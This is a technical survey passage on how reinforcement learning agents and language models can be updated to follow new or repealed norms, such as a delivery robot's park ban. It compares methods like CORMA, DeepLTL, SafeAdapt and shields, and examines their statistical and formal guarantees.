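Suppose the expert for park trips estimates 60 with a variance of 4, and the expert for speeding estimates 40 with a variance of 1. With equal weights, the mean is 44, closer to the more certain estimate. A robot that must obey both limits cannot earn more than the stricter one allows, so if 40 is correct, a target of 44 is too high. To avoid this, the router has to learn to give the speeding expert nearly all the weight in such states.

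Ni and colleagues use Mamba as the sequence model. Its computing time grows in proportion to the length of the input, whereas that of a transformer such as CDT grows with the square of the length. Each additional limit makes the input longer. In their tests, CORMA took 5 milliseconds per step and CDT took 8.

They measured compliance by dividing each cost by its limit and taking the largest result, so a value of at most 1 means the agent kept every limit on average. They first tested 30 combinations of limits that occurred in the training data. CORMA kept all the limits in 26 of them, a version of CORMA with a transformer in 14, and a version of CDT adapted to several limits in 5. All four of CORMA's failures were among the 15 combinations with three limits.

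They then tested new combinations on nine tasks with three limits each, without further training:

| Method | Average reward | Average worst cost | Tasks with all limits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, adapted to several limits | 85.2 | 1.85 | 0 of 9 |
| CORMA without experts and router | 82.1 | 1.48 | 2 of 9 |
| CORMA with a transformer | 81.9 | 1.20 | 3 of 9 |
| CORMA | 82.4 | 0.97 | 9 of 9 |

The experts and the choice of sequence model both seem to matter, since removing either led to violations on most tasks. CDT's violations here may not come from the change of limits, because it had already exceeded its limits in 25 of the 30 combinations from its training data.

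The new combinations were also close to the old ones. Ni and colleagues define the distance between a new combination κ and a training combination κ′ as

d = √( (1/N) Σᵢ ((κᵢ − κ′ᵢ) / κ′ᵢ)² )

where N is the number of limits. They use the distance to the nearest training combination, and in the test on nine tasks it was at most 0.05. Lowering each limit by 5 per cent, for example from 20 park trips to 19, gives exactly this distance. If only one of three limits changes, it can change by 8.7 per cent. A city that halves one of three limits produces a distance of 0.29. Ni and colleagues tested distances of up to 0.15, but on only one task. CORMA kept its limits there, while the other agents' violations grew.

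Their procedure for generating new combinations also includes relaxed limits, which are easier to keep. This may partly explain why CORMA succeeded on all nine tasks even though it failed on four of the fifteen familiar combinations with three limits.

Another test removed every logged run that kept all the target limits, so the agent could not succeed by copying a complete run. CORMA still kept the limits on all twelve tasks, while CDT kept them on one. This is encouraging for norm updates, because old logs may contain no run that complies with all the new limits.

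Neither GAS nor CORMA can adapt to a new kind of cost through a change of input alone. If the city starts to limit noise, an engineer may be able to calculate the noise from the old logs, but would still have to retrain the agent on them.

### A formula as an input

An engineer needs a formula to express a rule such as "stay out of the park until the medicine is delivered". *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains an agent that can follow formulas of linear temporal logic it has never seen. The method assumes a labelling function and a fixed set of propositions.

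During training, the agent receives random sequences of simple instructions, such as "reach the depot while avoiding the park, then reach the door". Each instruction has a set of things to reach and a set of things to avoid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid, and either outcome ends the episode. Training starts with single instructions and moves on to longer sequences once the agent does well.

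When an engineer enters a formula, the agent uses it as follows:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton that tracks progress, much like a monitor. Some of its states are "accepting", and a run satisfies the formula if it passes through accepting states again and again.
2. A search finds the paths from the automaton's current state to a loop that contains an accepting state.
3. The program turns each path into a sequence of things to reach and avoid.
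4. A value function from training estimates how well the policy would do on each sequence. The policy follows the best one until the automaton changes state, then the program chooses again.

Before the park ban, the delivery robot's formula is ♢ door. The ban changes it to ♢ door ∧ □ ¬park, which adds the park to the set of things to avoid. Since training covers sequences with and without the park in that set, a well-trained robot turns right at the start of the second map under the ban and left after its repeal. Under the ban, it avoids the one-way corridor because it has learned that the corridor then leads to a penalty.

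Step 4 also lets the agent choose between ways of complying. If the robot may deliver to the door or to a locker, and the only safe route leads to the locker, the value function should give the locker a higher value. Jackermeier and Abate compare their agent with two earlier methods. GCRL-LTL learns a policy for each proposition and combines the policies, but accounts for what to avoid only while carrying out a plan. LTL2Action feeds the structure of the formula to a neural network and rewrites the formula after each step.

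They tested 16 complex formulas in three environments, with five separately trained agents and 500 episodes per agent. In LetterWorld, the agent moves between letters on a small grid. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives between coloured zones. In FlatWorld, several propositions can be true at once. The average success rates were:

| Environment | Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
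| LetterWorld | 5 | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv | 6 | 62% | 87% | 93% |
| FlatWorld | 5 | 59% | 58% | 97% |

DeepLTL's success rate on individual formulas ranged from 86 to 100 per cent. An episode counts as a failure whether the agent entered a forbidden zone or merely did not finish. On six tasks that require repeated visits, like the delivery robot's inspections at the depot, DeepLTL completed 1.3 to 2.6 times as many rounds as GCRL-LTL.

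The formulas in these tests were new, but the agent had practised reaching and avoiding the same letters and zones in environments of the same kind. Adding a playground to the rules would require a new proposition, which the agent has not been trained on.

Even a combination of familiar propositions can be difficult for an agent. DeepLTL treats "a and b" as a separate goal from "a" and "b", so it cannot use what it has learned about each to achieve both. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) addresses this by giving the policy a Boolean formula for each step, so that the policy can learn what "and" means. In a later version of the paper, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) encode each formula with a network that mirrors its logical structure, and report better results than existing methods.

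Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, build the automaton step by step during the run, which helps with formulas whose complete automaton would be too large. They report that their agent handles complex formulas on which existing methods fail. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), the agent does not need to be given a labelling function, because it learns to recognise the propositions in raw observations while it learns the policy. This saves engineers work, but a labelling error can then make the agent break a rule it would otherwise follow.

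Each prohibition makes a formula harder to satisfy by removing routes, so *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) adds test formulas with longer sequences and more forbidden propositions to those from earlier work. A city that keeps adding bans would give its robots formulas increasingly like these.

One reason DeepLTL is awkward to use for norms is that, as with a shield, an engineer cannot rank them. If two norms conflict, someone has to weaken the formula.

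Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a related problem. Once the robot has entered the park, □ ¬park is permanently false. The search then finds no path to an accepting loop, so the policy receives no instruction. The engineer has to include the secondary duty in the formula from the start or supply a new formula after the violation.

The agent also trades safety against speed, because its training discounts later rewards. Suppose the discount factor is 0.98. A route of 5 steps with a 2 per cent risk of entering the park is worth at least 0.98 × 0.98⁵ − 0.02, or about 0.87. A safe route of 20 steps is worth 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the agent takes the risk. Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge that this discounted objective does not guarantee the highest probability of satisfying the formula. They chose it because they consider efficiency important in practice. Their method also works with a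 form of discounting that ignores the length of the route.

### Rules written as text

Language models can take their rules in ordinary language. In reinforcement learning terms, the model's state is the text so far and its action is the next word or part of a word. Rules at the top of the prompt, or in a document that the developer places there, are therefore part of the state, and an engineer can update them by editing the text.

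Rules written as text do not need a fixed list of propositions. A model trained on text about playgrounds can interpret "keep away from playgrounds" even if its earlier rules never mentioned them. But there is then no separate labelling function to define what counts as a playground. The model itself has to classify a lawn with two swings, for example, and its answer may change when the description changes slightly.

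Whether the model follows an edited rule depends on its training. Developers first train it to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the training prompts contain many different rules and the score depends on the rule in the prompt, the model scores higher by following the written rule. But if every prompt contains the same rule, the model can score just as well by learning that rule and ignoring the written version.

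Suppose a language model chooses routes for the delivery robots. Its rules have always allowed routes through the park, but the city now closes the park to robots after 8 p.m., and the rules are edited to match. If only one delivery in ten takes place after 8 p.m., a model that ignores the edit still complies in at least 90 per cent of deliveries, so a high overall compliance rate can hide a failed update. A useful test compares the model's choices before and after the edit in cases where the old and new rules allow different routes.

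Developers can also put a rule into the training reward. Lan's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), applies this approach to privacy norms. The norms concern contextual integrity, the principle that an agent should share only information appropriate to the context. For example, an assistant arranging a delivery may tell the courier the customer's address but should not mention the customer's illness.

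Lan tried two approaches. The first prompts the model to consider whether sharing each piece of personal information is appropriate. The second trains the model with reinforcement learning on about 700 automatically generated examples, which list the information the model may and may not share.

The training reduced inappropriate disclosure in all the models tested, while their usefulness for the task stayed about the same or improved. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark, where the prompt alone also reduced leaks. However, Lan found that the reward's design affects the balance between protecting information and completing the task.

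The "unseen" cases in the PrivacyLens test are situations outside the model's training data. The benchmark shows that a model can apply what it has learned about privacy to these situations, but it does not measure whether the model would change its behaviour if a norm changed. One could test this by taking information that the training examples forbid sharing, stating in the prompt that a new law permits sharing it, and counting how often the model shares it.

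After such a change, an engineer using the prompt would add a sentence about the new law. With the reward, the engineer would have to correct the lists in the training examples and train the model again, because the old norm is part of its weights. A trained norm can still influence the model when the prompt omits it or a user argues against it, which is an advantage until the law is repealed and a fault afterwards.

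Developers can combine the two by varying the rules in their document during training and rewarding the model for following the current ones. General norms that rarely change, such as discretion about illness, could stay in the reward.

### Why the assurance is statistical

A shield checks every state in its model, but a trained network has no comparable list to check, so engineers can only run the agent under a rule and count violations. Suppose they test a new formula in 2,500 simulated runs, as many as Jackermeier and Abate used for each of theirs, and find no violations. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 0.12 per cent, and a fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day might break the rule about once a day. This estimate applies only to the tested rule and assumes that the simulated runs resemble real deliveries.

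The following two theorems apply to such agents, but neither removes the need for testing. Jackermeier and Abate show that, with the form of discounting that ignores route length, the best policy for the training reward comes close to the highest achievable probability of satisfying a formula, averaged over a distribution of formulas. The gap shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1. Because the probability is an average, a policy could do well overall and still fail completely on a rare formula, which might be the one the city introduces next. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find.

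Ni and colleagues give a bound on how far CORMA's expected cost can differ from that of an ideal policy that keeps the limits. For limit i, the difference is at most

2 Cᵢ [ T (ξ₀ + ξ_π) + ½ T (T − 1) (Σⱼ ξⱼ + ξ_R + ξ_π) ]

T is the number of steps and Cᵢ is the highest possible cost of one step. Each ξ bounds a difference between CORMA and the ideal policy: ξ₀ in their starting conditions, ξ_π in their choice of actions, ξ_R in their reward targets, and ξⱼ in the remaining allowance for limit j. The theorem assumes these bounds hold, so someone would have to establish them for each new combination.

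Because of the factor T (T − 1), the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. For a run of 100 steps with three limits, a maximum cost of 1 per step and every ξ equal to only 0.01, the bound on the difference is 499, although the total cost cannot exceed 100.

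## Retraining only part of the agent

An engineer can fine-tune the agent by keeping the trained policy, adding the new norm's penalty to the reward and continuing training. If the agent consists of several networks, the engineer can also retrain just one of them. Both approaches use new experience, so they don't count as "without retraining", but they may take less work than the preparation that other methods need. On the delivery robot's second map, for example, 34 runs with a penalty were enough to turn the robot away from the park.

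### Catastrophic forgetting

The robot on that map uses a table, so each update changes only one entry. In a neural network, each weight affects the output in many states, so training in one situation can change behaviour in another.

Suppose the city bans robots from lawns and flower beds. The robot's network has learned to value a route at 5 − 4 × green, where "green" is 1 if the route crosses either and 0 otherwise. The city then lifts the ban on lawns. The engineer fine-tunes the network on routes across lawns without the penalty, and the weight on "green" rises from −4 to 0. The robot now also values routes through flower beds at 5, although they are still banned and the new training included none. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

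One remedy is to include routes past flower beds in the new training, with the old penalty. This makes training longer, and someone has to know which situations to include. Another is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier behaviour. The penalty grows with the square of the change. In the example, it might stop the weight at −2. The robot would then value lawns and flower beds at 3 each, which suits neither rule. The network can treat them differently only if it has an input that distinguishes them. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, point out that a strong enough reward can outweigh the EWC penalty, so EWC does not guarantee that the agent will keep following the old norms.

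### Training corrections into the network

A policy fix leaves the policy unchanged, so the agent must keep planning as long as the new norm applies. OFTEN-DEEPRL, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, instead builds the fixes into a neural-network policy. In principle, each correction can serve as a training example that pairs a state with the action the planner chose there. Training on it makes the network more likely to choose that action in that state and, because the weights are shared, in similar states. Once the network has learned the corrections, the agent can act without planning first.

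Neufeld and colleagues note that the method still requires an abstract model of the environment and handles only norms that apply at every moment. A network that copied the planner's decisions perfectly would also copy its mistakes. A proof that a particular plan complies with the norms does not extend to a network that has only learned to imitate such plans. Nothing in the training protects the old norms either, unless it includes situations in which they matter.

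Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) obtain corrections without a written model. Their framework searches for situations in which a trained policy behaves unsafely. It then uses fuzz testing, which tries many varied inputs, to find safe ways through those situations, and repairs the policy with these demonstrations. They report that this produces safe policies that perform well and requires no expert knowledge. For a norm update, an engineer could test for violations of the new norm instead of unsafe behaviour. This would require a simulator in which the agent can fail harmlessly.

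### Adding one network for a new duty

Correcting single actions is not enough if a norm requires a new skill. Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), separates what the agent ought to do from the skills it needs to do it. The test case is a robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People walk on the bridge, and some fall into the river and soon drown unless the robot rescues them.

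A reasoning unit contains defeasible rules and their priorities. Under one rule, a person in the water creates a duty to rescue that person. Under another, a person on the bridge creates a duty not to push anyone off. Separate components carry out these duties. The robot uses one policy to deliver packages and another to rescue people, and the rescue policy can be trained with deep reinforcement learning. The duty not to push people is a constraint, so a shield can enforce it.

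The amount of new training therefore depends on the norm update:

- If the city ranks rescuing above not pushing, only the order of the rules changes.
- If it adds a prohibition, the agent needs a new rule and a new constraint on its actions, but no new network.
- If it adds a duty such as rescuing people, the agent needs a new rule and a network trained for that task. The delivery network can stay as it is.
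- If a new reason leads to a duty the agent can already carry out, one new rule is enough. For example, a call for help could activate the existing rescue network.

The agent can also learn its rules from feedback. If it ignores a drowning person because it has no rule about rescues, a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, tells it that it had a reason to help, and the reasoning unit adds the rule. This takes much less experience than retraining a network, but the agent has to make the mistake first. An engineer who already knows the new norm could write the rule directly.

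Keeping the other networks fixed works only if they still perform well alongside the new one. The delivery network controls where the robot is when someone falls into the water. If it has learned a route far from the river, the robot may be too far away to reach the person in time, however well the rescue network is trained. A rescue may also leave the robot on a stretch of riverbank where the delivery network had little training, so the robot saves the person but fails to deliver the package. In both cases, the engineer has to train the two networks together or at least retrain the one that stayed fixed.

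In a separate set of experiments, Dargasz examines how to get the networks to work together, and lists training them simultaneously as future work. Initial tests showed that the agent can learn rules from feedback and act on the resulting duties, but also revealed limitations in the architecture and the implementation. The old rules stay in the reasoning unit, but the separation does not generally guarantee that the robot will still fulfil them, because that depends on how its networks interact.

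### Keeping the weights within certified limits

SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, lets the whole network learn but limits how far each weight can move. It has three steps:

1. A program lists every safety-critical state, meaning every state in which at least one action could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. For each, it records the safe actions. Engineers can supply this information as a rule, such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe".
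2. Another program computes a range around each weight of the trained network. Every network whose weights all lie within these ranges must choose a safe action in every safety-critical state. The program makes the ranges as large as it can.
3. The agent trains on the new task with an ordinary algorithm. After each update, any weight that has left its range moves back to the nearest edge.

The second step uses interval bound propagation to check all the networks in these ranges at once. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input is 2, their product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The program carries such intervals through the network, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the outputs. The intervals become wider with each layer, because the program allows for extreme values that may never occur together. It can therefore certify only small ranges for deeper networks, even if larger ones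 would be safe.

The program also needs a test for whether the agent's preferred action is safe. Let M be the largest number of safe actions in any safety-critical state. The test requires that, in each of these states, the safe actions have a combined probability greater than

M / (1 + M)

With three safe actions and one unsafe one, this threshold is 0.75. If the safe actions' probabilities add up to more than that, at least one of them is above 0.25 and the unsafe action is below 0.25, so the most likely action is safe. The converse does not hold. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.41, 0.1 and 0.1 and the unsafe one has 0.39, the most likely action is safe, but the safe total is only 0.61 and fails the test.

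The theorem states that every network within the certified ranges chooses a safe action in every safety-critical state of the old task. It holds after every update, whichever algorithm does the training, under four assumptions:

- The states and actions are finite in number.
- Every safety-critical state has a safe action.
- The original policy passes the test.
- The deployed agent always takes its most likely action.

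The last assumption excludes random exploration, but the agent still tries random actions during the new training, and some of them may be unsafe. A delivery robot that fine-tunes on real streets could therefore violate an old norm even though its weights stay within their ranges.

The theorem also uses one-step labels. In the corridor example, turning left breaks no norm, so a one-step label marks it as safe. If the robot cannot wait in the corridor, it has no safe action there, and the second assumption fails. An engineer with a model could solve this by computing the winning region and labelling as unsafe every action that a shield would block.

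Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. They trained agents on one map and then on a second with the holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten agents per method on a grid of 4 × 4 cells:

| Agent | Critical states handled safely, old map | Runs without a fall, old map | Reward, old map | Reward, new map |
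|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the agent made unsafe choices in only about one in eight critical states, but 90 per cent of its runs on the old map ended in a hole. A single state where the agent has forgotten the safe action is enough to end a run this way if it lies on the agent's route.

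In a second game, agents collected apples and had to avoid poisoned ones. Ordinary fine-tuning and EWC each left the agents with unsafe choices in 7 per cent of the critical states, although none of their runs on the old map reached such a choice. SafeAdapt left no unsafe choices there, but the agents' reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. On larger Frozen Lake maps of up to 8 × 8 cells, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record on the old map, though performance on the new map dropped modestly at the largest size.

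These experiments change the map but keep the rules the same. In Frozen Lake, the agent's input also shows which of the two maps it is on, so the network can learn a separate response for each. After a norm update, however, the robot drives through the same streets, so the old and new norms apply to the same inputs. The certified ranges may contain no policy that satisfies both. Anisimov and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee a successful policy within the ranges.

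Suppose the robot already avoids playgrounds and the city now bans it from the park. The engineer could certify the playground ban and then fine-tune the network with a penalty for entering the park. The robot's preferred actions would still respect the playground ban, but whether it obeyed the park ban would depend on how well the training went. If the city instead repealed the playground ban, the engineer would have to compute new weight ranges without it, because clipping the weights to the old ranges would keep the ban in place.

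### Recomputing the policy from a model

An engineer can also change the policy itself without giving the agent any new experience. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) does this with a model that includes all transition probabilities. Its example is a drone that carries hazardous biological material to a hospital in high winds. Each move has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The shortest route crosses a playground, which the drone should avoid with a probability of at least 75 per cent.

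They first check whether the drone's reward already leads it to avoid the playground. In their logic, an agent ought to bring about an outcome if its best policy for the reward guarantees that outcome. The check has three steps:

1. Compute the policy that earns the most reward.
2. Remove every action from the model that this policy does not take.
3. Use Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, to test whether the remaining model satisfies the formula, here "the probability of never reaching the playground is at least 0.75".

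An obligation in this sense follows from the reward. If the best policy crosses the playground, then under this logic the drone has no obligation to avoid it, whatever the city has decided. Designers can therefore use the check to find out whether their reward produces the norm they want. If it doesn't, a second algorithm changes the policy until it satisfies the formula, without changing the reward.

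This algorithm treats the probability of each action in each state as an adjustable number. It computes two gradients, which show how small changes to these numbers would affect the probability of compliance and the expected reward. The algorithm follows the compliance gradient whenever the probability of compliance is below the threshold, and the reward gradient otherwise.

The delivery robot's second map shows why the algorithm alternates. If the robot turns left into the park with probability p, its expected reward is 5 + 2p and its probability of compliance is 1 − p. An algorithm that followed the average of the two gradients, 2 and −1, would increase p until the robot always went through the park. If all rewards were ten times smaller, the same algorithm would reduce p to 0. The alternating algorithm settles around p = 0.25 in both cases, where the robot just meets the threshold and,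 with the original rewards, earns 5.5.

The drone's original policy had an expected reward of 142 but almost always crossed the playground. Following the average gradient raised compliance to nearly 100 per cent and lowered the reward to just under 110. The alternating algorithm kept compliance near 75 per cent and earned almost 120. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tried mixing the original policy with the most compliant one, but no mixture that met the threshold earned more than the most compliant policy alone.

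The method protects old norms only if the engineer includes them in the formula. If the old norms were penalties in the original reward, the algorithm may violate them to comply with the new norm. The engineer can instead use Storm to check each old norm after the change.

Conditional norms can also require a monitor. In another test, the drone was allowed to cross the playground if it first visited a checkpoint where its cargo was inspected. The policy that visited the checkpoint had an expected reward below 40 because its actions depended only on the drone's location, so it could not switch to the faster route after the inspection. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expect that going through the checkpoint would have been the better choice if a monitor had recorded the visit.

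The drone's map has only 16 states in which the drone can still act. The model checker also checked a policy on a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, taking 20 to 25 seconds per obligation on a laptop processor, but that test did not include changing the policy. For a delivery robot in a large city, writing an accurate model is likely to be more work than checking or changing the policy.

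In a further experiment, the agent knew how its moves worked but not where the rewards were, so it needed new experience. A shield blocked violations while the agent explored 24 random grids, on which it had to avoid coins that carried a reward. With the alternating algorithm, the policy's own probability of compliance rose towards the threshold and levelled off just below it. When the agent followed only the reward, it never broke the rule during training because of the shield, but the resulting policy would have complied less than 20 per cent of the time without it. An engineer who fine-tunes an agent behind a shield therefore has to test the agent unshielded before removing the shield.

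### Comparing the total cost

The phrase "without retraining" describes when an agent learns, not how much work a norm update takes. An agent that takes its rules as an input, for example, has already trained on many rules, including some that may never come into force. The following table compares the costs, with times from the experiments in earlier sections:

| Method | Before the update | At the update | At each step |
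|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | Write rules that link norms to actions | Edit the list | About 1 millisecond per proof |
| Planner | Write a model of the surroundings | Add the norm to the program | Up to 54 milliseconds in Pac-Man, 6.5 seconds with frogs |
| Shield | Model all relevant states | Recompute safe actions | Look up the permitted actions |
| Separate value estimates | Train one for each norm and find the weights | Adjust the weights | Add up the estimates |
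| Rules as input | Train on many different rules | Change the input | Run the network |
| Fine-tuning | Build a simulator | Train and test again | Run the network |

A planner's total computing time grows with every decision the agent makes, while fine-tuning takes a fixed amount. Training a Pac-Man agent from scratch took Neufeld and colleagues about 40 to 75 minutes on one processor core. At 54 milliseconds per decision, a planner uses that much time after 44,000 to 83,000 decisions. A robot that makes one decision per second for eight hours a day would reach that number within three days. A hundred such robots would together reach it in less than 15 minutes, and the engineer would still have to train only one network, which can be copied to all of them. The experiments used different agents, mazes and computers, so these figures are only rough.

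An engineer may first have to train 500 policies to find a suitable penalty, as Neufeld and colleagues did for each set of norms. At the same rates, the fleet's planners could run for one to two weeks before using that much computing time.

Preparing for future updates saves time only if enough of those updates happen. In the merchant experiments, calculating the weights for two norms took about two and a half hours. On another version of the merchant's map, a training run of 3,000 episodes took 4.5 seconds, so two and a half hours would have been enough for about 2,000 runs. But the weight calculation also ensures that the more important norm takes priority. Someone who retrains the merchant instead has to choose penalties that achieve this.

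Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice when the engineer has a good simulator, norms rarely change and many agents can share the result. It also suits norms that require a new skill, and it suits repeals because a filter cannot restore the value of a route that the agent learned to avoid. If a norm needs a new monitor, the engineer can add the monitor's state to the network's input without starting again. The weights on the new inputs start at 0, so the policy behaves as before until training adjusts them.

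Fine-tuning is a poor choice if the agent can only practise among people, because the agent would have to violate the new norm to learn from the penalty. It is also unsuitable if the norm takes effect immediately or changes again before training and testing are complete. For the park ban, a planner could keep the robots on the street for the first few days while the engineer fine-tunes the network in a simulator. The engineer could then test the new policy on the old norms as well as the ban before sending it to the fleet.

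## What an update does to a guarantee

Guarantees for learning agents are conditional. For example, a shield keeps the delivery robot out of the park forever if the robot starts in the winning region, the labels are correct and the model lists every possible move. A norm update doesn't affect the proof, but it can make one of these conditions false, sometimes at the same step the new norm takes effect.

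### The moment of change

Suppose the park ban takes effect while a robot is in the one-way corridor on the second map. The robot has to keep moving and the only exit leads into the park, so no method can prevent a violation. The shield's theorem remains true, but it applies only to runs that start in the new winning region, and the corridor is outside that region. A policy that minimizes violations still exists, but it now commits one. Numerical limits can cause the same problem. If the city lowers the limit from three park trips a day to one, a robot that has already made two that day cannot comply until the next day.

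An engineer can therefore set a safe switching condition, which lets the agent change to the new norms only when its state is in the new winning region. Corsi and colleagues' vehicle follows such a rule when it keeps its old shield until a later one covers its position. Checking the condition takes a single lookup, but the agent may never meet it. In a larger park, a robot that still follows the old norms might drive around all day without leaving.

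In *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021), a drone can be asked to change controllers at any time and must then eventually switch. A separate requirement covers its behavior during the transition, for example that it must always meet either the old specification or the new one. A function maps each state of the old controller to the state in which the new one starts.

A grace period replaces "eventually" with a number. It is the number of steps after the update within which the agent must reach the new winning region W, and until then its violations of the new norm do not count. A program can find the shortest sufficient period by working backwards from W:

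R₀ = W, and Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ { s : f(s, a) ⊆ Rₖ for some action a }

As before, f(s, a) is the set of states that might follow action a in state s. A state that first appears in Rₖ needs a grace period of k steps. On the second map, W contains the start, the street and the goal. The first round adds the park, whose exit leads to the goal, and the second adds the corridor, so a grace period of two moves is enough for every robot. To keep the old norms in force during the grace period, the program can restrict the calculation to actions that the old shield permits. If a state appears in no round, no strategy can guarantee that the agent will return to compliance, so someone may have to fetch the robot.

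The grace period excuses the violation but does not specify how the robot should behave in the park. A contrary-to-duty obligation can specify this, for example by requiring the robot to drive at walking pace.

The city can avoid these violations by announcing the ban in advance. Suppose it gives two moves' notice and the engineer adds a clock to the shield's model. A robot in the corridor then reaches the goal just as the ban takes effect. A robot at the start would still be in the park at that moment, so the shield sends it along the street. With three moves' notice, that robot could still go through the park.

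Georgescu and colleagues' repairs need no grace period because they only weaken rules and keep the agent's current state inside the new winning region. A new prohibition makes the rules stricter, so it may leave the current state outside that region.

For a fleet, the engineer also has to consider many positions and histories at once. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) distinguishes an update that is correct after one known history from one that is correct at any moment. An engineer updating a single robot can use the first kind if its log is readable, while the second kind suits a hundred robots updated at the same time. Synthesizing either kind has the same worst-case complexity as building a controller from scratch.

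### Duties in progress

When a new norm concerns a sequence of events, someone has to choose the state in which its monitor starts. Suppose the city introduces the rule that robots must deliver each parcel before noon on the day they collect it, and the rule takes effect at 11.30. One robot collected a parcel at 10.30 and needs another 40 minutes to reach the customer. The engineer has three options:

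- Start the monitor in "nothing due". The rule then covers only parcels that robots collect after 11.30, so this robot may arrive at 12.10 without a violation.
- Run the morning's log through the monitor. It registers the collection at 10.30 and moves to "delivery due". The robot cannot arrive before noon, so it is outside the new winning region from the outset.
- Start the monitor in "delivery due" if the robot is carrying a parcel. This requires no log, but it also covers a robot that is still carrying yesterday's parcel, to which the rule does not apply.

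The choice of start state thus determines whether a safety guarantee is possible for this robot. The city has to decide whether events before the update count, because the formula alone does not specify this. Replaying the log works only if it contains the labels that the new norm uses.

Removing a norm leaves open what happens to the duties it has already created. Suppose the city repeals the noon rule at 11.30, when a robot has a delivery due and is 20 minutes from its customer. If the engineer deletes the monitor, the robot may arrive in the afternoon, even though the customer may have stayed at home for the parcel.

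Finkbeiner and colleagues argue that a new controller should fulfil the obligations that the old one left open. In their example, a satellite orbiting Mars collects measurements from several ground stations and sends each station instructions in return. When one station breaks down, engineers have to update the satellite, or it will wait for that station's data forever. But if they restart it without the broken station, a working station might keep waiting for an instruction that the old controller still had to send. Every specification in the paper's experiments left obligations for the update to fulfil.

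They propose a logic, LiveLTL, in which the old specification creates no new obligations after the update but the new controller must fulfil the open ones. The noon rule can be written as

□ (collected → (¬noon U delivered))

After the robot collects a parcel, the whole rule for future parcels and the open duty ¬noon U delivered remain to be checked. When the rule is repealed, LiveLTL drops the rule but keeps the open duty. The robot must still deliver today's parcel before noon, but tomorrow's parcels don't have that deadline.

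This result depends on how the engineer wrote the rule. The negation of the earlier violation formula,

□ ¬(collected ∧ (¬delivered U noon)),

requires the same behaviour, since noon always comes. (The two differ only if the robot delivers exactly at noon.) However, LiveLTL treats the second version as a continuing prohibition, "it must not become noon while the parcel is undelivered", and ends it at the update. The robot's duty then lapses. Finkbeiner and colleagues acknowledge that LiveLTL depends on the form of the formula, and they leave it to the engineer to avoid ambiguous ones. The engineer therefore needs to know what the city intends. If it annuls the rule retroactively, for instance, the open duty should lapse too.

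### Labels and missed detections

A shield's proof shows that the robot complies with the norm according to the model's labels. If those labels are wrong, the robot can still violate the norm on the street.

Suppose the city bans robots from playgrounds, but no component recognises playgrounds. If the software sets unknown labels to "false", every action passes the check and the monitor records no violations. A log with no violations after an update may therefore mean that the new norm is not connected to any sensor. The engineer can test this by showing the robot a known playground and checking whether the label changes.

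A detector that usually works can still fail often over time. If it misses 2 per cent of playgrounds and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss in n encounters is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Encounters | Expected misses | Probability of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 35 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% |

A miss leads to a violation only if the robot then drives into the playground, so these figures are upper limits for violations. But a fleet of 100 robots that each pass five playgrounds a day would average ten misses a day. Keeping the probability of any miss in 1,000 encounters below 5 per cent would require a detector that misses at most about one playground in 20,000.

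If a second detector had the same miss rate and failed independently of the first, both would miss a playground 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent, of the time. But they may fail together, for example if a hedge hides the swings from both cameras on every visit. A detector that always misses the same playground out of fifty, and no others, also has a miss rate of 2 per cent. The engineer then needs to find that playground, and a map of playgrounds from the city may help more than another camera.

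A single error can have lasting effects in a monitor. If the labelling function wrongly reports "delivered" once, the noon rule's monitor returns to "nothing due" and the duty disappears from the robot's input. Testing labels one at a time is therefore not enough for norms about sequences. The engineer should also run whole recorded days through the monitor and compare its final states with what happened.

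### When the environment changes

Guarantees can also fail because the agent's surroundings no longer match the model. If ice halves a robot's braking power, the robot needs 4 metres to stop instead of 2, so a shield that uses the old model would let it slide into the park. A norm update can itself cause such a change. If a ban sends every robot onto the street, traffic there may no longer behave as it did when the engineer wrote the model.

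Three recent studies examine what one can still prove about a trained policy when it runs, without retraining, under dynamics different from those it was trained on. Their guarantees differ in strength and in the assumptions they require.

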